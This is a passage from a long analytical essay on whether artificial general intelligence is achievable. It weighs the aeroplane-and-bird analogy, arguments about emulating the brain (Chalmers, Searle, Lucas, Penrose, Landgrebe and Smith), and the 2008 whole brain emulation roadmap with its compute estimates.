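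Hayes and Ford also stressed that aircraft surpass birds in some ways and lag far behind them in others. Aeroplanes can fly at three times the speed of sound, but they doubted that one would ever land on a branch or scoop a swimming fish out of the sea. They expected AI to be similar, "lightning-fast" at some things and "curiously inept" at others. They were content with that, and looked forward to machines that did one job well, such as mowing lawns or preparing taxes. Anyone who uses their analogy to show that engineers can build an AGI is therefore drawing a stronger conclusion from it than they did.

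### The argument in steps

Written out in full, the aeroplane reply goes roughly like this:

1. Birds fly.
2. Aeroplanes also fly, in some respects better than birds, without copying how birds do it.
3. So people can sometimes reproduce a natural function without copying its natural form.
4. Intelligence is related to the brain in the way that flight is related to the bird.
5. So engineers can produce general intelligence without copying a brain.

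Step 1 is safe to accept. Step 2 is true if "copying" means copying mechanisms, since no successful aeroplane got its thrust by flapping, but false if it also includes copying principles such as the arched wing.

Step 3 follows, but only because of the word "sometimes". A single example refutes the claim that a natural function always needs its natural form, but it can't show that the form never matters. Drug makers, for example, largely kept the natural form when they replaced animal insulin, by making the human molecule itself or close variants of it. Kokotajlo calls the precedent of flight weak evidence and would like to see a survey of cases in which people tried to build something with an obvious biological counterpart. Without one, it is hard to say whether flight is typical.

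The argument depends mostly on step 4. Flight can be separated from birds because air pushes on every wing according to the same laws. The lift equation contains an area, a speed and two measured numbers, none of which is specific to animals. Hayes and Ford believed that intelligence has a counterpart to these laws. They compared psychology to the study of natural flight, AI to aeronautical engineering, and computer science to aerodynamics.

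Computation applies equally to brains and chips, but its general theory is far less specific than the lift equation. The Wrights could work out how much wing they needed for a given weight and speed. The theory of computation gives an engineer no comparable way to work out how big a system must be, or how to arrange it, before it can do a person's job. There may be no short list of principles to find. Marr's own method suggested this, since it used separate analyses for colour, depth and the shapes of shaded surfaces within vision alone.

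If intelligence had no compact principles, it would be harder to design, but engineers still wouldn't have to copy the brain. Evolution produced brains without any theory. Kokotajlo points out that engineers with enough computing power can also search for designs they couldn't work out by reasoning. So step 4 could hold even if intelligence is a large collection of tricks, although the comparison with aerodynamics would then mislead people about how the work is likely to go.

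Step 5 is sound only as a claim about what may be possible, not as a guide to which design would work. Langley's and Maxim's machines had fixed wings and propellers, as the Wrights' did, but neither achieved controlled flight. An aircraft that avoided the bird's method could succeed or fail, and the same must be true of an AI that avoids the brain's.

### What the brain's complexity is evidence of

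Kokotajlo uses the analogy for a narrower purpose, to answer people who argue that AI must be far off because the brain is complex, efficient and poorly understood. He says that the brain would look that way even if a simple artificial design would do the job. His subject is "transformative AI", which could include very powerful research tools that fall short of people in other ways, but the argument applies to AGI as well.

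Bayes's rule shows what this amounts to. Let H be the hypothesis that a simple design would be enough, and let E be the observation that the brain is complex, efficient and hard to understand. Then:

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

The last factor measures how much the observation should change the odds. If E is 95% likely when H is true and 99% likely when it is false, the factor is 0.96, and the odds barely change. These percentages are only illustrative, but Kokotajlo gives reasons to think both are high. A brain ten times larger would use ten times the energy and make birth harder. A childhood ten times longer would provide more experience but also more chances of being eaten. Evolution would therefore favour instincts and clever shortcuts even if size and training alone would have worked. It also tests millions of individuals over millions of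 generations, so elaborate designs are little harder for evolution to produce.

This argument seems right but limited. It removes a reason for doubt but leaves the odds about the same, so it shouldn't change the mind of someone who already thought that no simple design would work.

Kokotajlo also argues that a doubter who points to a property that brains have and machines lack must show that the machine needs it and that engineers won't find a way to provide it soon. His main example is learning from little data. People learn many things from far fewer examples than the AI systems of 2021 needed. He compares this with birds' efficient use of energy. A bird that used energy as wastefully as an aeroplane would soon die, but aeroplanes still fly. The doubter could reply that some jobs, such as running a company or leading an army, offer few chances to practise, so a slow learner would make too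 many serious mistakes. Kokotajlo considers that a good argument but was not persuaded by it. He suspects that someone in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly that flight was a long way off because machines lacked birds' efficiency and control. The lack of efficiency did not matter enough to prevent flight, and although control was necessary, the Wrights solved it within a few years.

### Does intelligence have a measure?

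A common objection to the analogy is that anyone can see whether a machine is flying, but nobody agrees on what would show that a machine is intelligent. Campaigne had already given up hope of agreement in 1964. Some of his friends would have called a machine intelligent if it outperformed some human being, and others only if it outperformed every human being. Hayes and Ford add that Turing's test doesn't help measure progress, because a machine that is convincing 90% of the time still fails.

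In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence II, Beyond the Turing Test* (July 2018), the roboticist Rodney Brooks describes two jobs that a generally intelligent machine should be able to do. One is to look after an old man at home for years. The robot would have to recognise his relatives, help him out of bed without hurting him, and decide whether to honour his request not to tell his children about an accident in the night. The other is to plan a hospital's dialysis ward as if nobody had ever built one, so that there would be few examples to learn from. Brooks offers no score for either job. He says people would have to keep evaluating these machines for years, just as no one earns a PhD by passing a single multiple-choice test.

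The objection is weaker than it looks, because the only obvious measure of flight is whether something flies at all. Even that can depend on a definition, since Maxim's machine flew only if leaving the ground without control counts. Whether an aeroplane flies "better" than a bird depends on whether we compare speed, range or the ability to land in a tree, so flight has many dimensions, as Armer said of thinking.

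Aircraft and AI development still differ in how well parts can be tested in advance. The Wrights could measure a model wing's lift in a wind tunnel, so they could identify a good wing before they had built a good aeroplane. No instrument measures how much intelligence a component will add to a finished machine, so AI researchers mostly have to build the system and then test it, which makes progress harder to predict.

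### Birds as teachers

Some writers accept the comparison with flight but draw the opposite conclusion. The forum post *brains planes blimps and algorithms* argues that an aeroplane is more like a bird than like a blimp, because the Wrights spent a long time studying birds and built a machine with wings. It concludes that AI is similarly more like a brain than like an ordinary algorithm.

The Wrights watched birds, although Orville later denied that this had taught them anything original, and the aeroplane shares its most important part, the wing, with birds. Admitting this is not much of a concession for someone defending claim C, because taking an idea from a brain is very different from replicating one. The blimp is also an awkward example for the post. Balloons carried people more than a century before aeroplanes did and owed nothing to birds, but they were slow and hard to steer in wind,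 so the more birdlike aeroplane came to be used for most flying. That suggests a more moderate lesson, that nature's solution can be a good source of ideas even when it isn't the only solution.

Brooks holds roughly this view. He accepts that a machine with human-level intelligence may not need to work much like a person, but people are the only model available, and he expects researchers still have a lot to learn from them.

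*When Planes Fly Better than Birds* (Banerjee, 2025), a short conference paper, also ends in compromise. Banerjee argues that slow neurons, limited memory and limited energy have shaped human thought, and that machines without these limits need not share all its habits. The paper cites AlphaGo, the protein-structure program AlphaFold and large language models as evidence. AlphaGo and AlphaFold are each superhuman in only one domain, so they show that narrow abilities don't need a human method, which most people already accepted about calculators.

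Banerjee also doubts the analogy itself, because flight depends on well-understood physical laws, whereas intelligence involves goals, values and contexts, and people want AI to be safe, comprehensible and fair as well as effective. Brooks likewise thinks that people won't accept machines too foreign for them to understand or like. These may be good reasons to want a machine that thinks in a human way, but they don't show that other kinds of machine wouldn't be intelligent. The analogy is little help in judging whether people would accept such machines, since passengers never needed to sympathise with an aeroplane.

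### Personal flight and the missing hundred

Brooks's more damaging point is that aeroplanes never gave anyone a bird's personal flight, though they carry people faster and farther than anything birdlike could. He writes that "a little more bird would not be all bad," because people still can't fly up from the ground and perch in a tall tree, or take off and land wherever they like without large, noisy machines.

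This matters because claim C is about *general* intelligence. Aircraft have never covered the full range of what birds do in the air, and no single aircraft comes close, so the analogy gives no example of engineers matching every part of a natural ability by other means. Taken literally, the analogy implies that machines will easily beat people at some tasks and fail at others, as Hayes and Ford expected.

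One possible reply is that few customers would pay for an aeroplane that perches, so the gap may reflect what people wanted from aircraft rather than what engineers could have built. Companies, by contrast, have strong reasons to want AI that can do every kind of intellectual work. This reply is reasonable, but it relies on facts about demand and about AI rather than on the aeroplane analogy.

Brooks also considers a taunt he says he heard often, that today's sceptics may be one insight away from embarrassment, like Lord Kelvin and others who declared heavier-than-air flight impossible less than a decade before the Wrights flew. Brooks thinks Kelvin's generation was missing control, and that AI is missing "at least a hundred such things". One is colour constancy, the ability to see a red object as red in different light. He said that the vision systems of 2018 were terrible at it, and that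 a care robot would need it to understand a request for "the red thing over there".

Brooks's list of missing abilities is the kind of argument Kokotajlo warns against, since critics could have written an equally long list about aircraft in 1895. Brooks partly answers this objection by tying his examples to jobs that would need those abilities, but he doesn't show that the hundred problems are separate. If one general learning method solved many of them together, the number of problems would be a poor guide to how long the work would take.

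### The Moon

Around 2020, Brooks replaced the usual analogy with a less hopeful one in *An Analogy For The State Of AI*. He compared AI research from 1956 onwards with balloons, kites and gliders, and deep learning, the training of many-layered networks of simple artificial neurons, with the engine that made powered flight possible. He expected deep learning to change the world as much as aeroplanes had. But he compared reaching human-level intelligence with reaching the Moon, which no improvement to an aeroplane would make possible. That needed rockets, which rely on different principles.

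He adds that nobody knows how deep the "gravity well" is, meaning how hard the problem will be once researchers understand it. He says that if the Earth were twice as wide and equally dense, today's chemical rockets probably could not put people into orbit, and if it were four times as wide, chemical rockets might never be able to.

A rough calculation supports him. At a fixed density, the speed needed for a low orbit is proportional to the planet's width. For Earth it is about 7.9 kilometres per second. The best chemical rockets expel their exhaust at about 4.5 kilometres per second. Ignoring air resistance and other losses, a single-stage rocket must weigh e^(7.9/4.5) times as much at launch as it does in orbit, or about 6 times. On a planet twice as wide the ratio is about 33, and at four times the width it is about 1,100, so a modest change in a problem can make a method that used to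 work impractical.

Brooks admits that he started with his beliefs and then found an analogy to fit them, which weakens the Moon story as evidence about AI. The story shows how deep learning could transform the world and still fall short of human-level intelligence. It gives no reason to think that human-level intelligence is out of deep learning's reach, as the Moon is out of an aeroplane's, rather than just a long way off. A reader commented under the essay that the space between the Earth and the Moon is empty, whereas there should be many useful partial successes between current AI and human-level AI. The commenter prefers a comparison with organic chemistry, where chemists made more and more of the molecules of life after people had said that this would take a vital force.

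The Moon is also an odd example to use against claim C. If Brooks is right, engineers need a new invention, and his example of one is the rocket, which resembles a bird even less than an aeroplane does.

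## Would a working copy of a brain have general intelligence? The argument since 1980

The aeroplane analogy does not help us assess claim A, that a faithful replica of a human brain would be an AGI. The argument for claim A is that human brains produce general intelligence, so a copy that does whatever a brain does should produce it too. Most objections are about whether a computer could do whatever a brain does. Assuming that somebody already has a working copy makes it easier to see which objections affect claim A.

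### The emulation argument

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set the argument out in steps:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, people will be able to emulate that machine.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So there will be AI before long, unless something prevents it.

Chalmers allows "before long" to mean centuries. He uses "AI" to mean an artificial system at least as intelligent as an average human, which is close to an AGI. Disasters could prevent such a system from being built, as could a decision not to build one.

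Step 1 requires less than it seems to, because "machine" here just means a complex system whose parts obey laws and affect one another in lawful ways. Hearts and kidneys are machines in this sense, and nothing in biology suggests that the brain is an exception. Anyone who rejects step 1 has to believe in something like a non-physical mind that changes what the brain does. Chalmers has some sympathy with dualism about consciousness but sees little evidence for a dualism this strong. He doesn't think the matter is entirely settled, however.

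Step 2 requires much more. Chalmers supports it by claiming that computers can simulate microphysical processes as closely as anyone likes. People often defend that claim by citing the Church–Turing thesis, but the original thesis is about mathematics. It holds that a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory, can carry out any calculation that a person could do by following rules mechanically. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on assessing consciousness in AI, points out that the argument about brains needs a *physical* Church–Turing thesis, on which computers can also reproduce what physical systems do. That is a conjecture about physics. Step 2 also requires people to measure a brain well enough to start the simulation in the right state, which no thesis about computability can guarantee.

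Step 3 is nearly the same as claim A. Chalmers defines emulation as simulating the brain's internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. He also measures intelligence entirely by how a system behaves or is disposed to behave, so step 3 is almost true by definition. However, roughly half of all people are less intelligent than average, and an accurate copy of one of them wouldn't be an AI in his sense, which requires at least average human intelligence. The builders would have to copy someone who meets that standard.

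### The simulated storm

The best-known objection to step 3 predates the argument by thirty years. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a set of rules in English. People pass in questions in Chinese. He follows the rules to match the characters by shape and pass back other characters. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Since he is running a program in the room, he concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

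Searle then considers the "brain simulator reply", which supposes that the program simulates the actual neuron firings in a Chinese speaker's brain. He finds this an odd reply for AI researchers to give, since he thought the whole idea of AI was to explain the mind without studying the brain. He answers it by replacing the rules for matching characters with water pipes. Each connection between pipes corresponds to a synapse, a man turns valves as a program directs, and Chinese answers come out at the far end. According to Searle, neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, and the man could in principle memorise the whole system and do the "neuron firings" in his imagination.

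A man could operate this system only in principle. If the brain has 260 trillion synapses, the low end of Schons's range, and each has one valve, turning every valve once at one per second would take him about eight million years. When we feel sure that nothing in the system understands Chinese, we may be picturing a few dozen pipes, so that feeling is weak evidence about a system too large for anyone to picture.

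The computer scientist John McCarthy answered a later version of the argument in his *Letter to Scientific American about Searle article* (1990). He pointed out that computers constantly run interpreters, which are programs that carry out other programs, and that a man who has memorised the rules is doing the same thing. McCarthy favoured the "systems reply", the view that the understanding belongs to the whole system and not to the man. If that is right, the man's ignorance of Chinese would prove little, since an interpreter can run a chess program without having any chess rules built into it.

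Searle also points out that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to drench us, so nobody should expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything. This is convincing about storms because they produce water. But a brain's output to the outside world is mostly signals to muscles, and a computer can send equivalent signals to a loudspeaker or a robot arm. Similarly, a simulated calculator gives real sums. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, the computer scientist William Rapaport (2023) makes the general point that an emulation of something that handles information can be the real thing.

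The two sides dispute whether understanding is more like rain or more like a sum. But Searle accepts that solving problems is like a sum. He says that his desk adding machine can calculate without understanding anything, and he stipulates that the room's answers match a native speaker's. By the same reasoning, a simulated engineer could design a bridge that stays up, and Searle would deny only that it knew what a bridge was. Most definitions of AGI concern performance, so his argument does not affect claim A.

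Even on understanding, Searle objects to programs, not to copies. He thinks a machine with neurons, axons and dendrites sufficiently like ours obviously could think, because duplicating the causes would duplicate the effects, and he allows that some other chemistry might work too. So on his view, a hardware replica of a brain might understand things even if a software emulation did not. He doesn't explain which of the brain's causal powers matter, and his critics have concentrated on this gap. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) argues that anyone who denies that a brain simulation is conscious must name the missing structure, whether biological, electromagnetic or quantum, and explain why consciousness requires it. It doesn't claim to prove that computation is enough for consciousness.

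*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, lists an argument from gradual replacement. Suppose engineers replace a person's brain bit by bit with artificial parts that do the same jobs. The person keeps thinking and talking as before, so if experience depended on biology, it would have to change or disappear while thought continued, which seems implausible. This makes it more believable that a copy would be conscious, but no test of behaviour could confirm that, since the person would behave the same with or without experience.

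### Is human thought computable?

J. R. Lucas, Roger Penrose and Hubert Dreyfus disputed an earlier point in the argument, denying that a computer could do what a human mind does.

Lucas, a philosopher, based his 1961 argument on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules, and it is consistent if they never lead to a contradiction. Gödel showed how to construct, for any consistent formal system that can handle basic arithmetic, a true sentence that the system cannot prove. Lucas held that every machine embodies some formal system, so every machine has a sentence that it can't produce as a truth but that a person can see is true. He concluded that no machine is a complete model of the mind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* quotes his later description of the argument as "a schema" for refuting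 whichever machine an opponent proposes.

The weak point in Lucas's argument is the claim that a person can see that the Gödel sentence is true. To see this, the person has to know that the system is consistent, which may be easy for a textbook system. Nobody could know that a system matching a whole human brain was consistent, and it probably wouldn't be, because people contradict themselves. Turing had already made the related point that the objection assumes a machine that makes no mistakes, and that intelligence doesn't require this. *Strong Determinism vs. Computability* discusses Turing's reply but doubts that it is complete, because a machine that makes random errors is still subject to Gödel's theorem. But a machine would have to escape the theorem to be as intelligent as a mathematician only if mathematicians escape it, which is what Lucas needed to prove.

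Penrose, a mathematical physicist, also used Gödel's theorem, and suggested that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Dreyfus, a philosopher, denied that the brain works by applying rules to symbols. Chalmers replies to both in much the same way, that the brain could still be a mechanical system. Engineers could in principle build a device that works as the brain does, whether the brain relies on special quantum processes or on something more basic than symbols.

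Dreyfus's objection barely applies to brain emulation. An emulation's rules describe how neurons respond, so it needs no rules for thinking, just as a console emulator needs no rules for where a game's monsters go. Penrose's objection is more serious because, if he is right, no program on an ordinary computer could faithfully copy a brain, though a replica built from the right physical parts still could. Lucas also allowed that people might one day make something out of silicon with a mind of its own. All three objections therefore challenge step 2, at least for ordinary computers, but none shows that a working copy would lack general intelligence.

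### Is emulation the only route, and is it impossible?

In a 2022 book, the AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argued that AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons. Landgrebe and Smith (2025), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, the second edition, keep the same core argument. Rapaport, who works at the same university as Smith, reconstructs it in eight steps. Most of the weight falls on these:

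- The human brain is a complex system.
- The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain in software.
- It is mathematically impossible to model complex systems in a way that predicts their behaviour.
- So an AGI is impossible.

The "only way" premise amounts to denying claim C. Rapaport replies that most AI researchers want to reproduce what the brain does, not the brain itself. Human intelligence also covers a range, and a machine only has to fall within it. He compares the argument to saying that a ladder is the only way to reach the Moon and that no ladder is long enough. The comparison shows that the premise lacks the support it needs, but not that there is another way to reach general intelligence, which depends on how far engineered AI can go.

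Rapaport finds two claims in the impossibility premise: that nobody currently knows a mathematical method for modelling complex systems, and that no such method can exist. The conclusion needs the second, stronger claim, but he thinks the book supports only the first. The book compares its result to Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, but it gives no comparable proof. Instead it cites physicists who thought the necessary advance impossible, and stresses how large that advance would have to be. In the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022), Smith says it would take a revolution in mathematics more significant than the invention of calculus. Rapaport replies that people before Newton and Leibniz could have been just as pessimistic about physics.

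Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, give the argument a more precise form, based on ergodicity. Roughly, a process is ergodic if one long run of it has the same average as many separate runs. They borrow the example of a gamble that is not ergodic. Each round multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chances. The average across players grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6) ÷ 2 = 1.05. But over time, a single player's money changes by a factor of about √(1.5 × 0.6) = 0.949 a round, a loss of about 5%. After 100 rounds, the expected average is about 130 times the original stake because of a few enormous winners, but a typical player has only about half of one percent of the stake left.

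Landgrebe and Smith hold that human intelligence and its surroundings are non-ergodic too, so no sample of past behaviour can be adequate for training a model. That may be a difficulty for systems that learn from samples, but an emulation copies the brain's parts and lets them run. Non-ergodic processes are hard to forecast from averages, but that doesn't make them hard to simulate. A few lines of code can simulate the gamble round by round, and most of the simulated players will lose nearly everything, as real ones would.

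They answer that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only "one trajectory" and would not be a predictive model of an open environment. That is true, but a person's life is also one trajectory, and people manage without a predictive model of everything around them. Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, compare the best possible emulation of a mind to a weather forecast, which only partially emulates the weather. A forecast goes wrong after a couple of weeks, but the model keeps producing weather that could have happened. A brain copy that diverged from its original in the same way would meet Sandberg and Bostrom's softer standard.

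Landgrebe and Smith make a better argument about measurement. They accept that simulating a brain may be possible in principle, but say that nobody can obtain the necessary equations and starting conditions. By their count, those would include the quantum state of roughly 10²⁶ particles, which nobody is likely to measure. A copy at the level of neurons, with ten numbers for each of 520 trillion synapses, would need only about 5 × 10¹⁵ numbers, or about one for every twenty billion particles. Nobody knows whether that level of detail is enough, so this part of the dispute is about whether a copy is feasible in practice.

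Rapaport also objects that an AGI doesn't need a perfect emulation, since people get by with partial and imperfect models of the world. Landgrebe and Smith have replied that they never asked for perfection, and that nobody knows how to produce the emulation at any level of exactness. If so, their objection again concerns making the copy. They are materialists and don't argue that a working copy would lack some non-physical ingredient. When they deny that the brain is a machine, they mean that equations can't capture its behaviour, which is compatible with step 1 as Chalmers intends it.

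### What a faithful copy has to include

Claim A still depends on what "faithful" covers. In terms of Sandberg and Bostrom's equation, x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), a copy can have the wrong state x, rule f or input I.

The copy has to start in the state of a developed brain. A copy with perfect wiring and average synapse strengths might have the general layout of a human brain but lack anything a particular person had learned, such as French.

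The rule has to include plasticity. A model that treats synapse strengths as constants has the wrong rule, even if it predicts every spike correctly for the first few seconds.

A brain emulation needs a source of input and somewhere to send its output. Zanichelli and colleagues treat it as an open question whether a faithful emulation needs a body, and if so how closely the body must resemble the original. Abilities learned with one body may not transfer to another. But the brain has orderly maps of the senses and muscles, which engineers could use to connect it to a generic body, real or simulated. That might be enough if the body gives working feedback from its surroundings and the emulation can adapt to it. Adapting requires plasticity, so a copy without it would need a body much closer to the original. The substitute body can still lack a good deal, since being blind or paralysed doesn't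 make people less intelligent.

### An adult, a newborn and a frozen adult

Suppose three copies all work as intended and have suitable bodies. The first is of an adult and the second is of a newborn, both with plasticity. The third is of the same adult, but with every lasting change switched off, so it can't form memories.

| Definition of AGI | Adult | Newborn, when first switched on | Frozen adult |
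| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median human on most cognitive tasks (Genewein and colleagues) | Yes, if the original was | No | Perhaps, if most of the tasks are short |
| Well-educated adult across ten abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Yes, if the original was well educated and had no weak ability | No | No, because it can't store new memories |
| Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work (OpenAI) | No | No | No |

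People usually imagine a copy of an adult, which meets the more modest definitions if the builders choose the right person. It fails OpenAI's because nobody outperforms other people at most kinds of work. The meaning of "can do" is also unclear. A copied lawyer can't fly a helicopter or read Japanese today, but could learn to do either. If an AGI must already have every skill, no copy of one person qualifies. It seems more reasonable to count what the copy could learn in about the time a person would take, and by that standard a copy of a capable adult qualifies.

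A perfectly accurate copy of a newborn's brain would not yet be an AGI, though it might become one. Rapaport recalls Turing's suggestion in 1950 that people might raise a machine from childhood. A copied newborn would need years of company, conversation and teaching, as any baby does. Its builders would also have to copy the rules by which a young brain grows, which are more extensive than the rules by which an adult brain learns. If the potential to learn were enough to make the copy an AGI, any machine that could eventually grow into one would already qualify. A baby that could later learn algebra cannot do it yet, so it is better to call this copy a possible future AGI.

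The frozen adult would be the easiest to mistake for an AGI. It could talk, reason and use everything the original knew on the day of the scan. It could probably also follow a conversation for a while, since holding a thought in mind seems to depend more on continuing brain activity than on lasting changes. In a short test it might do as well as the unfrozen copy. But Hendrycks and colleagues give storing new long-term memories a tenth of their total score, so the frozen copy could score at most 90%.

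That probably understates the problem, because so many tasks depend on memory. The frozen copy couldn't learn a new job, get to know a colleague or remember a month's work. It could keep a diary and reread it every morning, but the diary would take longer to read each day, and the copy couldn't learn a skill like playing the violin from notes alone. Some people with severe amnesia live in a similar way, though many of them, unlike the copy, can still learn new skills through practice. The copy also couldn't get used to a new body. If its builders gave it arms of a different length, it would misjudge its reach every time. Learning is one of the intellectual tasks that people can do, so a copy that can't learn is not an AGI in the full sense.

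## The 2008 plan to copy a brain without understanding it

Claim B is about how to make a working copy of a brain. The most detailed early plan is the roadmap that Sandberg and Bostrom published in 2008, after a two-day workshop with invited experts in Oxford the year before. They hold that a team needs a database of the relevant low-level facts about one brain, plus the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. The team therefore has to understand the components, but not what the circuits compute. For example, the brain may bind ideas together by making groups of neurons fire in rhythm. If the rhythm comes from the properties of the neurons, an accurate model of the neurons will produce it too, even if the programmers have never heard of the theory. The team would need wider knowledge of the brain only to tell which measurements matter and to test the result.

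### From a dead brain to a running program

Technicians would first preserve, slice and scan a dead brain, as they do to map a connectome. They must cut cleanly enough to match every nerve fibre on one side of a cut with its continuation on the other. The thinnest axons can be 50 nanometres across or less, and the consensus at the workshop was that a scan would need a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. A brain of 1.4 litres contains roughly 10²¹ blocks of that size, so storing one byte for each would take about a billion terabytes.

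Software then traces the wiring through the images and sorts the neurons into types. It also has to estimate from a cell's appearance how the living cell behaved, a step Sandberg and Bostrom list among the plan's main uncertainties. The finished database is far smaller than the images, and they estimate that a model of spiking neurons would need 8,000 terabytes.

Next, the team assigns a mathematical model to each neuron and synapse. A common simple one treats the neuron as a leaky counter. In each time step of length Δt, the program updates the voltage Vᵢ of neuron i:

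Vᵢ ← Vᵢ + (Δt/τ)(V₀ − Vᵢ) + Σⱼ wᵢⱼsⱼ

Here V₀ is the resting voltage, τ sets how slowly the neuron drifts back to it, and wᵢⱼ is the strength of the synapse from neuron j. The term sⱼ is 1 if neuron j has just fired and 0 otherwise. When Vᵢ crosses a threshold, neuron i fires and its voltage resets. A further rule changes the strengths w over time, which gives the model plasticity. Someone filling in these equations has to know τ, the threshold and the strengths, but not what the neuron contributes to a thought.

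The copy also needs a body and surroundings, real or simulated. People deprived of sensation or movement develop intellectual and perceptual problems within days, so a copy without either might soon stop behaving like its original. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that simulating surroundings convincing to every sense would take several hundred trillion operations a second, and a body with realistic muscles about a hundred trillion. Both are tiny compared with the computation needed for the brain. The spinal cord also learns, so a scan that stops at the neck would lose some of the person's control over movement. A generic cord might do instead, but the copy could then spend months in something like rehabilitation. The cord has only about 13.5 million neurons, so it would be easier to scan it as well.

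Finally, the team compares the copy with the original. An experimenter could train an animal before scanning it and see whether the copy still gives the trained response. To test the tracing software, programmers could grow an artificial network on a computer, cut it into virtual slices and check whether the software recovers the original wiring. Sandberg and Bostrom wanted teams to practise on a worm with 302 neurons or a similarly simple animal, then on snails or insects, then on mice, and then on larger mammals before trying a human brain.

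*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* also defines grades of success. A "functional" emulation shows only basic brain activity, such as the slow waves of deep sleep. A "species generic" one has the full range of human behaviour and learning, and an "individual" one keeps most of a particular person's memories and skills. Claim A needs at least the species-generic grade, because a model could reach the functional grade by sleeping and waking like a brain without being able to think.

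### How fine the copy must be

The plan relies on what physicists call scale separation, which means that small-scale details affect the larger scale only through a few summary quantities. Computers have this property, so a programmer who emulates an old console can ignore the currents in its chips and track only the ones and zeros. Turbulent water lacks it, so nobody can predict the large swirls without following the small ones. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation is infeasible if brains also lack scale separation.

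They describe eleven levels at which someone might try to copy a brain, adapted from a scheme that the neuroscientist John Fiala presented at the workshop. They give the computing power each level would need in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where an operation is a step of arithmetic such as an addition or multiplication. The table shows the years in which they expected that computing power to become affordable, under two different trends.

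| Level | What the model tracks | FLOP/s | Memory (terabytes) | Year, supercomputer trend | Year, ordinary-computer trend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Modules | High-level information processing | No estimate | No estimate | – | – |
| 2. Regions | Connections among about 100,000 brain regions | No estimate | 0.00003 | – | – |
| 3. Populations | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 50 | 2008 | 2023 |
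| 4. Spiking neurons | Each neuron's spikes and each synapse's state | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 | 2019 | 2042 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Voltages, currents and ion channels within each neuron | 10²² | 10,000 | 2033 | 2068 |
| 6. Metabolism | Concentrations of transmitters and other small molecules | 10²⁵ | 10⁶ | 2044 | 2087 |
| 7. Proteins | Protein concentrations and gene activity | 10²⁶ | 10⁷ | 2048 | 2093 |
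| 8. Protein complexes | The states of assembled proteins | 10²⁷ | 10⁸ | 2052 | 2100 |
| 9. Cell interior | Where those complexes are | 10³⁰ | 10⁹ | 2063 | 2119 |
| 10. Molecules | Every molecule's position and motion | 10⁴³ | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 2111 | 2201 |
| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules | No estimate | No estimate | – | – |

Levels that require more computing power require less understanding of the brain. At level 10, a team needs to understand little beyond the mechanics of molecules, which physicists know well, but the computation is infeasible. At level 1, the computation might be modest, but the team would need something close to a full theory of what the brain does. A team can therefore substitute computing power for understanding, but the plan works only if the team has enough of both for at least one level.

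In an informal poll, most of the workshop's participants put that level somewhere from 4 to 6. Two were more hopeful about coarser models. Two others thought the first emulations might need elements of level 8 or 9, even if level 4 or 5 would be enough for later ones. Fiala thought that nothing coarser than level 4 could capture an individual brain and that level 6 or finer was probably necessary. The roadmap thanks only thirteen participants, several already known for their interest in copying brains, so the poll can't be taken as the view of neuroscientists in general. The range is also wide, since level 6 takes ten million times as much computing as level 4.

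The estimate for spiking neurons is easy to derive. Almost all the work in the voltage equation comes from the sum over synapses, so the program needs about one operation per synapse per step:

10¹¹ neurons × 10⁴ synapses per neuron × 1,000 steps a second = 10¹⁸ FLOP/s

Sandberg and Bostrom's table lists ten operations per synapse, which would give 10¹⁹, so their total is correct only if each synapse takes only one. Schons's range of 260 to 520 trillion synapses would lower the answer to between 2.6 × 10¹⁷ and 5.2 × 10¹⁷. For electrophysiology, Sandberg and Bostrom divide the neurons into 10¹⁵ compartments and update each 10,000 times a second. At 1,000 operations per update, that makes 10²² operations per second. Adding metabolism requires ten times as many compartments with a hundred substances in each, which brings the total to 10²⁵.

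### Matching a brain's abilities is a different task

Carlsmith (2020) arrived at a much lower figure in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts and concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, given the right software. Carlsmith considered estimates from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed.

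Some of the gap between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸ operations a second comes from how often the program updates each synapse. The roadmap's estimate is based on updating every synapse a thousand times a second, whether or not a spike has arrived. If neurons fire about once a second on average and the program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, 10¹⁵ synapses need about 10¹⁵ operations a second.

Sandberg and Bostrom also estimate what it would take to reproduce the brain's internal chain of cause and effect, while Carlsmith estimates how much computing is enough to produce the same quality of work, such as reviewing a scientific paper within a week. One of Carlsmith's methods models the brain's mechanisms, but only in as much detail as the tasks require. Another starts with the computing needed to do the job of a part of the brain that engineers can already approximate, such as the retina, and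 scales it up to the whole brain. Neither method finds the minimum computing needed, because the most efficient way to do a task may be nothing like the brain's.

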